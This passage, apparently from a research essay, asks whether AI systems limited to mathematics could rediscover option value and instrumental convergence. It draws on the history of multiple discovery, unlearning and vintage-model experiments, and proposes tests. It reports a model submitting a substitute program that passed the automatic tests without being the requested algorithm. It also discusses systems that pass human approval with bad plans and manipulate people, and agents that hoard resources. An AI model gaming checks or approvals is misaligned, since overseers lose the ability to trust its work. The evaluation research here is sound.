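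If four groups look without the tool and all succeed, the evidence favours "easy" by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1. If only the first group works unaided and all four succeed, the evidence favours "easy" by only 3 to 1. The three groups with the tool had a 90% chance of success whether the result was easy or hard, so their success is not evidence either way.

The real fields fall between these extremes. Ramsey, Hart, and Arrow and Fisher reached related ideas from different starting points, while Omohundro began with a theory of rational choice that others had developed over decades.

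For an AI system restricted to mathematics, however, it matters which tools the fields shared. Such a system would probably have expected values, dynamic programming and Blackwell's theorem, because they are all mathematics, so we want to know how often people who already had these tools went on to find the result. But the discoverers were also all used to thinking of a government, a firm, a bird or a machine as something that makes choices, and a system could know all the mathematics without ever having seen anyone do that.

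## Whether repeated discovery shows that a result is easy

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, the telephone, natural selection and sunspots, which four astronomers each found in 1611. Ogburn thought some inventions were probably inevitable once a culture had the parts for them. Once a culture had boats and steam engines, for example, someone was very likely to build a steamboat.

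Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have been made only once. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810. Other people later made the same discoveries independently.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that this idea was itself a multiple, because Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, among many others, had already put it forward. He thought that geniuses exist, and that a genius makes alone discoveries that many lesser scientists would eventually have made between them. If he was right, a very strong reasoner could expect to find most of what a whole field would find.

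### What chance alone would produce

Chance can also produce duplicates. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for an apple on a tree that has a thousand apples. Several hands will land on some of the apples, and none on many others. If a large number of people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows the Poisson distribution:

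P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery, and μ is the average number who do. If μ is 1, a thousand possible discoveries should include 264 multiples, which happens to be the number Merton had collected.

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
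| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the same distribution to longer lists and concluded that multiples are mostly a product of chance. If discoveries were nearly inevitable, pairs of discoverers would be unusual. Suppose ten people work on each problem and each person has an even chance of solving it. Fewer than one problem in a thousand would go unsolved, and exactly five people would solve a problem more than five times as often as exactly two. In the real lists, pairs are by far the most common kind of multiple. The lists fit an average close to one discoverer per possible discovery, which implies that people miss more than a third of possible discoveries.

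That last figure depends heavily on the model, since nobody can count the discoveries that nobody made.

### A larger count

The bottom row of the table fits worst, because Merton had 17 cases where the model predicts 4. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess on a much larger scale. They searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that had displaced an older paper on the same problem. Let a be the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. The new paper's score is then

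D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

If a is 70, b is 10 and c is 120, D is 0.3. A high score means later researchers mostly cited the new paper instead of the work it built on. Among the top 2% of papers by this score, 62% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% if fields were assigned at random.

Li and colleagues counted high-scoring papers as a multiple discovery if they had displaced the same reference. Among 12,564 influential papers, the distribution of group sizes had a long tail, with far more large groups than expected under the Poisson model. They found the same pattern in Merton's list, in Simonton's 1,434 multiples and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures.

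Li and colleagues conclude that Merton was right about inevitability even though the Poisson model is wrong. But a long tail of discoveries with many discoverers also appears if only some discoveries are easy. Suppose one possible discovery in ten has an average of three discoverers, and the rest have an average of 0.1. Discoveries with five or more discoverers are then over 300 times as common as they would be if every possible discovery had the overall average of 0.39. In this example, 95% of the easy discoveries are made at least once, but only about 10% of the others are.

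In this example, a discovery that one person made has a 15% chance of being easy. If two people made it independently, the chance is 85%, and if three did, it is 99%. Repeated discovery can therefore be strong evidence that a result is easy, even if most results are not.

The calculation requires the discoverers to be independent, but a long tail can also arise because they are not. For instance, one success may draw other people to the problem. The citation score can't be used to distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

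### Whether the duplicates are the same

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are a clearer case. In 1936 each showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Church used a notation for functions and Turing used an imaginary machine, but Turing then proved that their definitions of what is computable agree. Fisher tried to give a similar proof for the two economic option values but failed.

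Most multiples have no such proof, and the count depends on how broadly we describe the discovery. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of the incandescent light bulb before Thomas Edison. An essay about late inventions on The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, credits only Edison's laboratory, because the earlier bulbs were too expensive or burned out too quickly to be useful.

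Scientific papers raise the same problem. Michaël Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of "paper twins" in medicine and biology, papers that other researchers habitually cite together for the same finding. He remarked in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more identical than others.

Even by a strict standard, many results have been discovered more than once. *Re-inventing Willis* counts a rediscovery only when someone reaches the same result in the same way. One of its examples is the branching process, a model of families in which each member leaves a random number of offspring. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Cournot worked it out in the 1840s, and Francis Galton and Henry Watson did so again in the 1870s to study how surnames die out. Researchers had found it five more times by 1944, in subjects as different as genetics, polymers and nuclear chain reactions.

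People who say that four fields discovered option value have this kind of history in mind. But only some of the results about option value have such a history. These include the several proofs that free information never hurts and the two discoveries of quasi-option value in 1974, but not the Dixit-Pindyck value, the hoarding inequality or the theorems about most goals.

### Discoveries that nobody repeated

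A list of discoveries made more than once doesn't show how many were made only once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy therefore looked for studies that start from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In the database of protein structures, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Among American patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

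If there is a 2.5% chance each year that someone else will find a result, there is a 60% chance that nobody will find it within twenty years. The typical discovery is therefore far from inevitable in that time.

*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) also reports critics' objection that Merton's theory doesn't account for discoveries made only once. Merton answered that publication prevents a second discovery, because nobody has a reason to look for something already in print. He also observed that researchers worry a great deal about priority, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among his more plausible arguments. Researchers would have less reason to hurry if they didn't expect someone else to make the same discovery.

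We can test Merton's answer by looking at periods when scientists did not hear of each other's work. Cavendish's unpublished work supports it, but larger cases are less favourable. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely stopped reading and citing each other, and the topics of their papers grew further apart each year. If their discoveries had been inevitable, they should have kept finding the same things separately.

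Soviet and American mathematicians also worked in partial isolation, for much longer. When that isolation ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. Capable people with similar training had evidently gone decades without finding some of each other's results.

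Clancy thinks important ideas are less likely to go undiscovered, because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is 12%. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance is clear only in hindsight. Few people look for these, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a long time before another succeeds.

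Merton accepted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified very well. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried. Two successes in three attempts would suggest that a problem was easy, and two in three thousand would suggest that it was very hard, but a list of repeated discoveries would record either case as two discoveries.

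### People who learned the same things

Some discoveries coincide because the discoverers had read the same things or talked to each other. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied engineers developing mobile phone standards. They compared the engineers' patents with the attendance lists of 77 earlier meetings, attended by 939 people from 53 firms. Firms produced more similar inventions after receiving the same information. The effect was stronger if the inventors had met in person, which made similar inventions up to about five times as likely.

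Kang and Bekkers chose engineers with similar training, so their results concern contact between people who already think alike and don't show what effect the training had. Engineers may also choose to attend meetings on problems they are already working on. Still, the study shows that even people at competing firms can be far from independent.

Merton could accept all of this, because he thought multiples happened because scientists inherit the same knowledge and attend to the same problems. But if shared training is part of the explanation, multiples show only that people with certain tools and a certain question tend to find the answer. They don't show whether people without them would find it too. Since the four fields shared many of their tools, their agreement is mostly evidence about people who already have the tools and the question.

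### Four meanings of "easy"

*Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) relates ease to size for things such as mammals and minor planets, because people tend to find the large ones first. A theorem has no size in this sense, and someone who calls it easy could mean any of four things:

1. It has a short proof.
2. People are likely to ask the question it answers.
3. People who come across it are likely to notice that it matters.
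4. People find it soon after the necessary tools exist.

The difficulty of proving a result doesn't always match how readily people think to look for it. Fermat's Last Theorem was famous for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it, so mathematicians had asked the question and thought it worth answering, but the proof was extremely hard. The learn-first inequality is nearly the opposite case, since its proof takes one line but nobody remarked on it for centuries.

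The table compares three results with the newest piece of mathematics that each of them needs.

| Result | Newest mathematics needed | First known derivation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free information never hurts, in its simplest form | Expected value, 1650s | Ramsey, 1920s | About 270 years |
| Quasi-option value | Expected value, 1650s | Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, 1974 | About 320 years |
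| Threshold for an irreversible investment | Itô's lemma, about 1950 | McDonald and Siegel, 1982 | About 30 years |

The investment threshold is by far the hardest of the three to derive, but it had the shortest delay. By 1982 many economists were studying options and looking for new uses for the theory. In the 1650s only a handful of people knew what an expected value was, so much less work was done during the longer delays than their length suggests. The Roots of Progress makes a similar allowance for inventions, on the grounds that gaps should be longer when there are fewer educated people and less money for research. But economists and statisticians were numerous by 1900, and the shorter proofs still took decades more to appear.

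The hardest part of option value is noticing that it matters. Ramsey left his proof unpublished, and by 1980 economists had largely forgotten Hart's reasons for keeping plans flexible. Merton describes how a published finding can get lost among everything else scientists publish, so that someone has to discover it again. If people had immediately seen the importance of the theorem about free information, they would have taught it, and Good would not have needed to prove it in 1967. Rediscoveries decades apart therefore suggest that a result is easy to prove and also easy to overlook.

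### Why economists took so long

Weisbrod described option demand in 1964, and the papers on quasi-option value followed ten years later. Either the idea was harder to think of than its simple proof suggests, or hardly anyone had looked for it.

A question can be urgent long before anyone can answer it. Seventeenth-century sailors badly needed a way to find their longitude at sea, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how this drew Newton and others to study the Moon's motion. But Newton's lunar theory also depended on the physics in his *Principia*, and inaccurate astronomical measurements limited what he could do with it.

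The mathematics needed for option value was available before economists asked the question. *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution*, from 1916, observes that people may perfect one invention and never conceive of another with much the same technical preconditions. It attributes the difference to what a society wants and what it draws people's attention to. To ask about quasi-option value, someone had to be calculating whether an irreversible project was worthwhile and counting what would be lost by going ahead. In 1936, the United States Congress began to require that the benefits of flood-control projects exceed their costs. Until the 1960s, few economists treated wild land as a benefit that a dam would destroy.

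This can't be the whole explanation, because analysts spent decades calculating whether to build dams without noticing the value of waiting. They asked whether a dam was worth building, but not whether it was worth building now. After 1964 economists discussed options explicitly, but for most of the next decade they argued about how much a visitor would pay to avoid risk. They answered that question fairly well, but working on it drew their attention away from what could be learned by waiting.

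The length of the delay before a discovery doesn't show whether the question was hard or just rarely asked. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone asks a question, and a 90% chance that whoever asks it finds the answer. The chance of a discovery is then 0.9% a year, and the average wait is about 111 years. The wait is the same if someone asks every year but has only a 0.9% chance of success, but in that case about 110 people fail, on average, before one succeeds. Many people tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, while nobody seems to have struggled to prove that it helps to learn before choosing. Failures often go unrecorded, as Merton warned, but it is hard to imagine many mathematicians failing at a proof this short.

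The history therefore suggests that the result was delayed more because people hadn't asked the question than because the answer was hard to find. This makes the history a poor guide to what a stronger reasoner would do, because greater ability shortens the search for a proof, and the proof was never the obstacle here. Asking the right question may also take ability, but it may depend more on encountering the right problem. Experiments on AI models can vary ability and exposure to the problem separately, which the historical record doesn't allow.

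Arrow's career is the best evidence that the mathematics did not hold economists back. He published work on when to stop gathering evidence in 1949 and on irreversible investment in 1968, but he and Fisher combined the two ideas only in 1974.

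## Experiments on AI models that lack the knowledge to be rediscovered

Researchers who study AI models can decide beforehand what a model knows, give it the question and repeat the trial hundreds of times. Programs were repeating old discoveries long before today's language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues had developed by 1987. It searched tables of measurements for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. A search of this kind can find Kepler's third law, in which the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period is about the same for every planet. But BACON's designers chose which quantities to put in the table, so the program didn't have to come up with the question itself.

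Language models add another difficulty, because their training data usually includes the discovery already. The easiest way around this is to disguise the question, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein* by rewriting well-known discoveries as puzzles without their usual technical terms. A model may still recognise the puzzle, so other researchers have tried to produce models without the relevant knowledge, either by removing it from a trained model or by training a model only on text written before the discovery.

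### Making a model forget an algorithm

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can make a discovery for itself. The researcher would first use unlearning to remove a theorem or algorithm along with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of facts from which the model could piece it together. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. The model would then try to derive the result again, and the attempt would be checked with a proof checker or a hidden set of tests. Yang ran no experiments, but suggested starting with the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text.

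Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a test of this kind on 20 classic algorithms, including that one. They used three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each model and each algorithm they made a separate copy that had unlearned only that algorithm, in three steps:

1. They taught the model to say that it had never heard of the algorithm. To get realistic examples, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the model's puzzled answer, and then put the name back.
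2. They asked the model 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, many times over. A second AI model gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary exercises mixed into the training helped to preserve the model's other skills.
3. They gave the model a programming problem that the algorithm solves. It could run code and submit up to 20 solutions, and after each failure it received written feedback, normally from another copy of itself.

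A solution counted only if it gave correct answers, ran about as fast as the real algorithm and passed a manual check. Each model made 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach and 128 with step-by-step instructions in plain language.

Even when Zhao and colleagues gave the model no hint, they told it which problem to solve. In one example, they asked it to invent a method for finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, and specified how quickly the running time could grow with the size of the network. Edsger Dijkstra, who originally devised the algorithm, also had to decide that the problem was worth solving.

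### What the models recovered

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 20 algorithms.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, general hint | After unlearning, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81% | 30% | 39% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38% | 7% | 13% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80% | 35% | 41% | 73% |

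Nine of the 20 algorithms, including Knuth-Morris-Pratt, were never recovered by any model without hints. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with difficulty ratings from a website where programmers practise for competitions. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with easier ratings, none of the 6 with harder ratings, and neither of the 2 without ratings. With general hints, the models recovered 5 of the 9 missing algorithms, and with step-by-step hints they recovered all 9.

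The one easier algorithm that no model recovered is the most informative for option value. It finds which candidate has more than half the votes in a list while storing only one name and one number. It starts with the first vote's candidate and a count of 1. Each further vote for that candidate adds 1 to the count, and each vote for anyone else subtracts 1. If the count is 0, the next vote's candidate replaces the stored one, with a count of 1. For the votes A, B, A, C, A, the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the algorithm ends with A, who has three of the five votes. It always finds a majority winner because the other votes are too few to cancel all of the winner's.

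This program takes only a few lines, and before unlearning, two of the models found it in over 95% of attempts. Afterwards, no model found it without a hint, and the best success rate with a general hint was 5.5%. With step-by-step instructions, one model succeeded every time. The algorithm is easy to write and check but hard to think of, much as the learn-first inequality seems to have been.

One model submitted a different program that passed every automatic test. It picked 64 votes in a fixed but haphazard order and checked whether any candidate named on them had a majority. Each pick has a better than even chance of being for the winner, so the program almost never fails on an ordinary list. Zhao and colleagues rejected it because someone who knew the order could write a list that makes it fail. Rejecting it was fair in a test of whether models can recover a particular algorithm, but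 a model trying to complete a task may need only a substitute that works.

A model that fails all 128 attempts may still be able to rediscover an algorithm. If it had a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would fail all 128 of them 28% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that feedback helped the models succeed more often but didn't increase the number of different algorithms they recovered. One model succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without feedback, 30.1% with feedback from a copy of itself, and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model, but it recovered 10 algorithms in all three cases. The models seem to settle on an approach early and then refine it, so starting again many times may achieve more than revising one attempt.

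### Whether the models had really forgotten

After unlearning, the three models left the algorithm out of 96%, 94% and 90% of their test answers. This doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone. Gemma-4-12B solved the shortest-route problem in 52% of attempts before it unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm and in 88% afterwards, which is hard to explain if it had forgotten the method. Zhao and colleagues accept that unlearning may be incomplete. Because any leftover memory would help the models, they treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent.

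But the unlearning could also have made the models look less able than they were. For the shortest-route algorithm, the model that gave out rewards was instructed to fail any answer that correctly described the algorithm's main steps, even if the answer presented them as "a fresh derivation". The training therefore penalized deriving the algorithm, which the experiment later asked the models to do. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training only on questions about the algorithm and never on the programming tasks. They also point out that the models did well with step-by-step hints, so the models could still write the program. But those hints supply the main steps, so the results can't show whether the models were unable to think of the steps or had learned to avoid them.

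Unlearning an algorithm sometimes damaged a model's other abilities. Gemma-4-12B scored 82% on a mathematics competition before unlearning, but only 46% after it unlearned one of the hardest algorithms and 53% after another. This damage can't fully explain why models failed to recover the algorithms, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept nearly all of its mathematical ability after unlearning the same two and still recovered neither.

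In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact but blocked each model from writing the first part of the algorithm's name, or of related names, while it worked. They also added two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The average success rate across the four models fell by 23 percentage points. One of the algorithms splits a network in two by removing connections with the smallest possible total weight. The two smaller models went from recovering it in most attempts to never recovering it, while the larger models still recovered it in 31% and 69% of attempts. Each of the larger models recovered all 20 algorithms at least once.

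This suggests that small models rely heavily on a name to recall a method. Part of the drop may have occurred because the blocked text sometimes included useful symbols. For the shortest-route problem, one model could no longer write V or E as separate symbols, which programmers use for the points and links of a network. With names blocked, the four models also did slightly worse on unrelated tests of mathematics and programming.

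### Models trained on old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date, so later knowledge doesn't have to be removed from it. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest vintage models, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues gave it examples of Python programs and asked it to write new ones. With 100 tries at each problem, it produced only one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, and small changes to the examples. In its best answer, it was shown a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the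 alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. They found that larger vintage models do better at this, but progress is slow.

Keeping later facts out of talkie's training data proved difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and some of the laws he signed. Levine and colleagues report that it had also learned about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in when a library gives a book the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts them too. Levine and colleagues also used recent versions of Claude to train talkie to hold conversations, which they say inevitably influenced its behaviour.

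Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with their model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, editors' names and web addresses. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words all came from an old source document or a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still consider it difficult to remove every trace of later knowledge.

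Michael Hla made the most direct attempt at Hassabis's test with GPT-1900, also called Machina Mirabilis. He trained it on text from before 1900, then trained it further on physics books. According to the description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The description of another, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard version's training data included some later text, so Hla also trained a version on a stricter collection.

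The journal *Nature* reported on these projects in 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on that report, reports that Hla gave the model the evidence that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model usually failed, imitating the style of old physics books without connecting the observations. On the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets, but it did nothing with the suggestion.

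These failures are weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could do, because the models are poor at much simpler tasks. Luo and colleagues gave several of the models two sets of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Intended cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
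|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% |

Some questions may assume knowledge that nobody had in 1900, which would put vintage models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on school science was unlikely to discover relativity, whatever text it was trained on. Old text is scarce and badly transcribed, so today's vintage models lack ability as well as knowledge, and researchers can't tell which of the two caused a failure.

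### Facts that no training text states

A model can also produce true statements that appear nowhere in its training data. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts, such as the year Stephen King published *The Shining*, from systematic facts, such as 2.345754 being less than 8.754. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only by reading it, but it can work out a systematic fact from a rule.

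Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) think the evidence makes many scientific discoveries plausible without settling them. Their paper, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, examines what kind of training data helps a model guess such discoveries correctly. Their answer uses a statistical rule published in 1953 by I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free information. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much remains unseen.

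Let μ be the share of training examples that appear only once. Suppose the plausible but unsettled statements each have a probability between α and β of being true, and let ρ be the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside this plausible group. If the data set is large and the model's probabilities match the real frequencies well, the chance that a statement from the model is a discovery lies roughly between

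α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ

If μ is 30%, α is 20%, β is 50% and ρ is 40%, between 3.6% and 15% of the model's statements will be discoveries. With these values of α and β, the model must also produce between one and four plausible falsehoods for every discovery.

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two models on materials that were in a public database in November 2024. They then described the properties of materials that first appeared in a September 2025 version and asked the models for the chemical formulas. They varied how many training examples had a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared only once in the training set, while keeping the total number of examples the same. The more of these one-off examples a model was trained on, the more new materials it identified. The pattern also held when every training set contained the same number of different combinations,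 and for predicting changes to DNA sequences.

A model trained on DNA alone did much worse at finding materials, and one-off examples of DNA did not help it. This somewhat supports the idea that limiting a model to one subject keeps it from making discoveries in another. But materials science depends on facts about the world that genetic data doesn't contain. The learn-first inequality instead follows from rules about averages and maxima that are the same in every subject.

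Even when the data contain a simple rule, a model may not find it. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model the orbits in many simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about each system, but it produced a different law for each one, and all of these laws were wrong.

### Deriving from premises and proposing them

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that such failures occur because language models cannot perform the abduction that a new scientific theory requires. He divides reasoning into deduction, which applies a rule to a case, as in a proof; induction, which finds a rule that fits many cases; and abduction, which proposes an explanation for something surprising. He believes that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction.

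His example is general relativity. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly in a way that Newton's theory did not predict. They suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Einstein instead proposed a new account of gravity. He had very few observations to generalise from, and he could not deduce his starting assumptions from anything, because they were the premises.

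According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can do the easier kind of abduction, choosing the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with symptoms. Proposing Vulcan was close to this, since astronomers already knew that planets disturb one another's orbits. He thinks models can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. For that, he believes they would need a simulation of the physical world to experiment with, as Einstein experimented with imaginary lifts. But he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

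Zahavy supports his claim with one historical case and an argument about how language models work, not with an experiment on models. The vintage models' failures fit his view, but they fit just as well with the simpler explanation that those models are weak. Hla's model did once propose something like packets of light but could not develop the idea.

Even if Zahavy is right, the limit he proposes gives little reason to think that a model could not find option value. Arrow and Fisher described a choice that people already faced, included the fact that the planner would learn something before choosing again, and compared averages. Once someone has described the choice this way, the rest is deduction. Describing it takes some imagination, but it doesn't require explaining a surprising observation or inventing a new theory of how the world works.

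### What stronger systems proved in 2026

Results from frontier systems, the most capable AI models available, leave little doubt that AI can make discoveries by deduction. Zhang reports that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In July, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a map defined by polynomials can be undone near every point, then another such map undoes it everywhere. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention this result and another in which OpenAI's models helped construct a fluid flow that breaks down after a finite time under the Navier-Stokes equations. Williams reported that in November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

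The two inequalities behind option value are trivial to prove compared with any of these proofs, so a designer can't rely on the proof being too hard for a capable mathematical system. Zhao and colleagues' results don't show that AI in general is bad at finding methods it has not learned, because their models were far smaller than the ones that produced these proofs.

But people had already posed all of these problems, and mathematicians had marked them as important. Akhil Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, for example. The systems had also read a large mathematical literature, including earlier attempts. Their successes show what AI can do when given the question and the surrounding knowledge, but not how often a system would come up with an unfamiliar question itself.

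The Erdős result comes closest to an exception. Mullainathan considers it real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching through every possibility, though he adds that the AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature. That may be enough to rediscover option value, since Arrow and Fisher also combined ideas that were already available.

### How to test for option value

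None of these experiments tested whether a model could rediscover option value or instrumental convergence. Yang's proposal could be adapted to test this, but the first difficulty is deciding what to remove. It would be easy to remove the terms "option value", "real option" and "value of information", but removing everything that leads to the learn-first inequality would also mean removing averages and maxima, and a model without those could do very little mathematics. The test would have to leave the mathematics in place and remove only discussions of waiting, learning and keeping choices open.

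Experiments could also start with vintage models. The papers on option value described earlier and Hosiasson's paper on the value of evidence all date from after 1930. Ramsey's note existed by then but was unpublished. The training data of a model with talkie's cutoff should therefore contain none of the theory, unless later text had leaked in. It would still include advice such as "look before you leap" and "save for a rainy day", so the test could only show whether the model turned common sense into a general result. A model trained only on mathematics would be closer to a domain-restricted system, as long as its designers also left out textbooks on statistics and decision-making that explain the value of information.

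The researchers would then vary how much of the question they revealed. They could use the example of the project that costs 100 and will turn out to be worth 150 or 70.

| What the researchers provide | What the model has to add |
|---|---|
| The learn-first inequality | A proof |
| The project and all four plans | A comparison of the plans' averages |
| The project, the date when its value will be known, and the question "Should the firm invest today?" | The idea of waiting |
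| Definitions of averages and maxima, and a request for useful theorems | The question as well as the answer |

The first two rows test deduction, and a strong mathematical system should pass them easily. Zhao and colleagues' test without hints is most like the third row, because it states the problem and leaves the model to find the method. The last row is closest to what Arrow and Fisher did. A proof checker could grade answers to the first row, and simple arithmetic would be enough for the next two. For the last, people would need to judge whether a theorem was about choosing after learning, and whether the model had picked it out as important or just listed it among hundreds of others.

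The researchers would also need to distinguish reasoning from a remembered slogan, because a model that always recommends waiting would get the basic example right. They could charge the firm a gradually rising fee for the right to wait. A model that had worked out the value of waiting would recommend investing at once when the fee passed 15, and it would assign no value to waiting if the firm was going to learn nothing. If the model had only absorbed the advice to keep one's options open, it would go on recommending delay.

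If the researchers used unlearning, they should not penalize the model for deriving the idea again. They should also have a second copy of the model unlearn something unrelated, such as the rules of a card game. If both copies did badly, the cause would be general damage rather than the missing knowledge. Running the test on models of several sizes would show whether the last row of the table gets easier as ability increases, or stays hard after the other rows have become trivial.

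Instrumental convergence would need two further tests, one of whether the model can predict what most agents would do and one of whether it does the same itself. In the first, the researchers could describe a choice between a branch that leads to one final outcome and a branch that leads to nine, without using words such as "power" or "survival", and ask which branch an agent with unknown preferences would probably take. A system that knew only mathematics could treat this as a probability problem and answer that the agent has a nine in ten chance of taking the second branch.

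For the second, researchers could give a model a game in which it collects tokens before it learns what its goal will be. In one version, the tokens could later buy any of several things it might need. In the other, they would be worthless, as stated in the rules. A model that collected tokens only in the first version would have worked out that they were useful. One that collected them in both would be more like the agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests, and its behaviour would have come from habits learned in training.

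## What can be withheld from a capable mathematical reasoner

People who have proposed restricting what an AI system knows have usually wanted to withhold information about people or about the system itself, not theorems. In a 2015 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Eric Drexler suggested that developers could build problem-solvers with superhuman ability in one subject each. They would limit the information each system received while learning, and restart it from a saved copy to control what it kept from its tasks. Drexler thought developers could combine these specialists into highly capable systems that still lacked what a dangerous agent would need.

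### Keeping a system ignorant of people and of itself

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should do more work on AI that doesn't model human preferences, thinking or behaviour. Suppose a system designs a transit network and the city's engineers approve the plan. If the system knows about transit but not about engineers, the plan probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what engineers tend to approve, it may have produced a bad plan that looks good.

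Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that ignorance would limit the damage from programming errors. If a mistake made a system pursue the opposite of its goal, a system with a goal about puzzles would do less harm than one with a goal about human welfare. A system without a good model of human psychology would also be less able to manipulate people.

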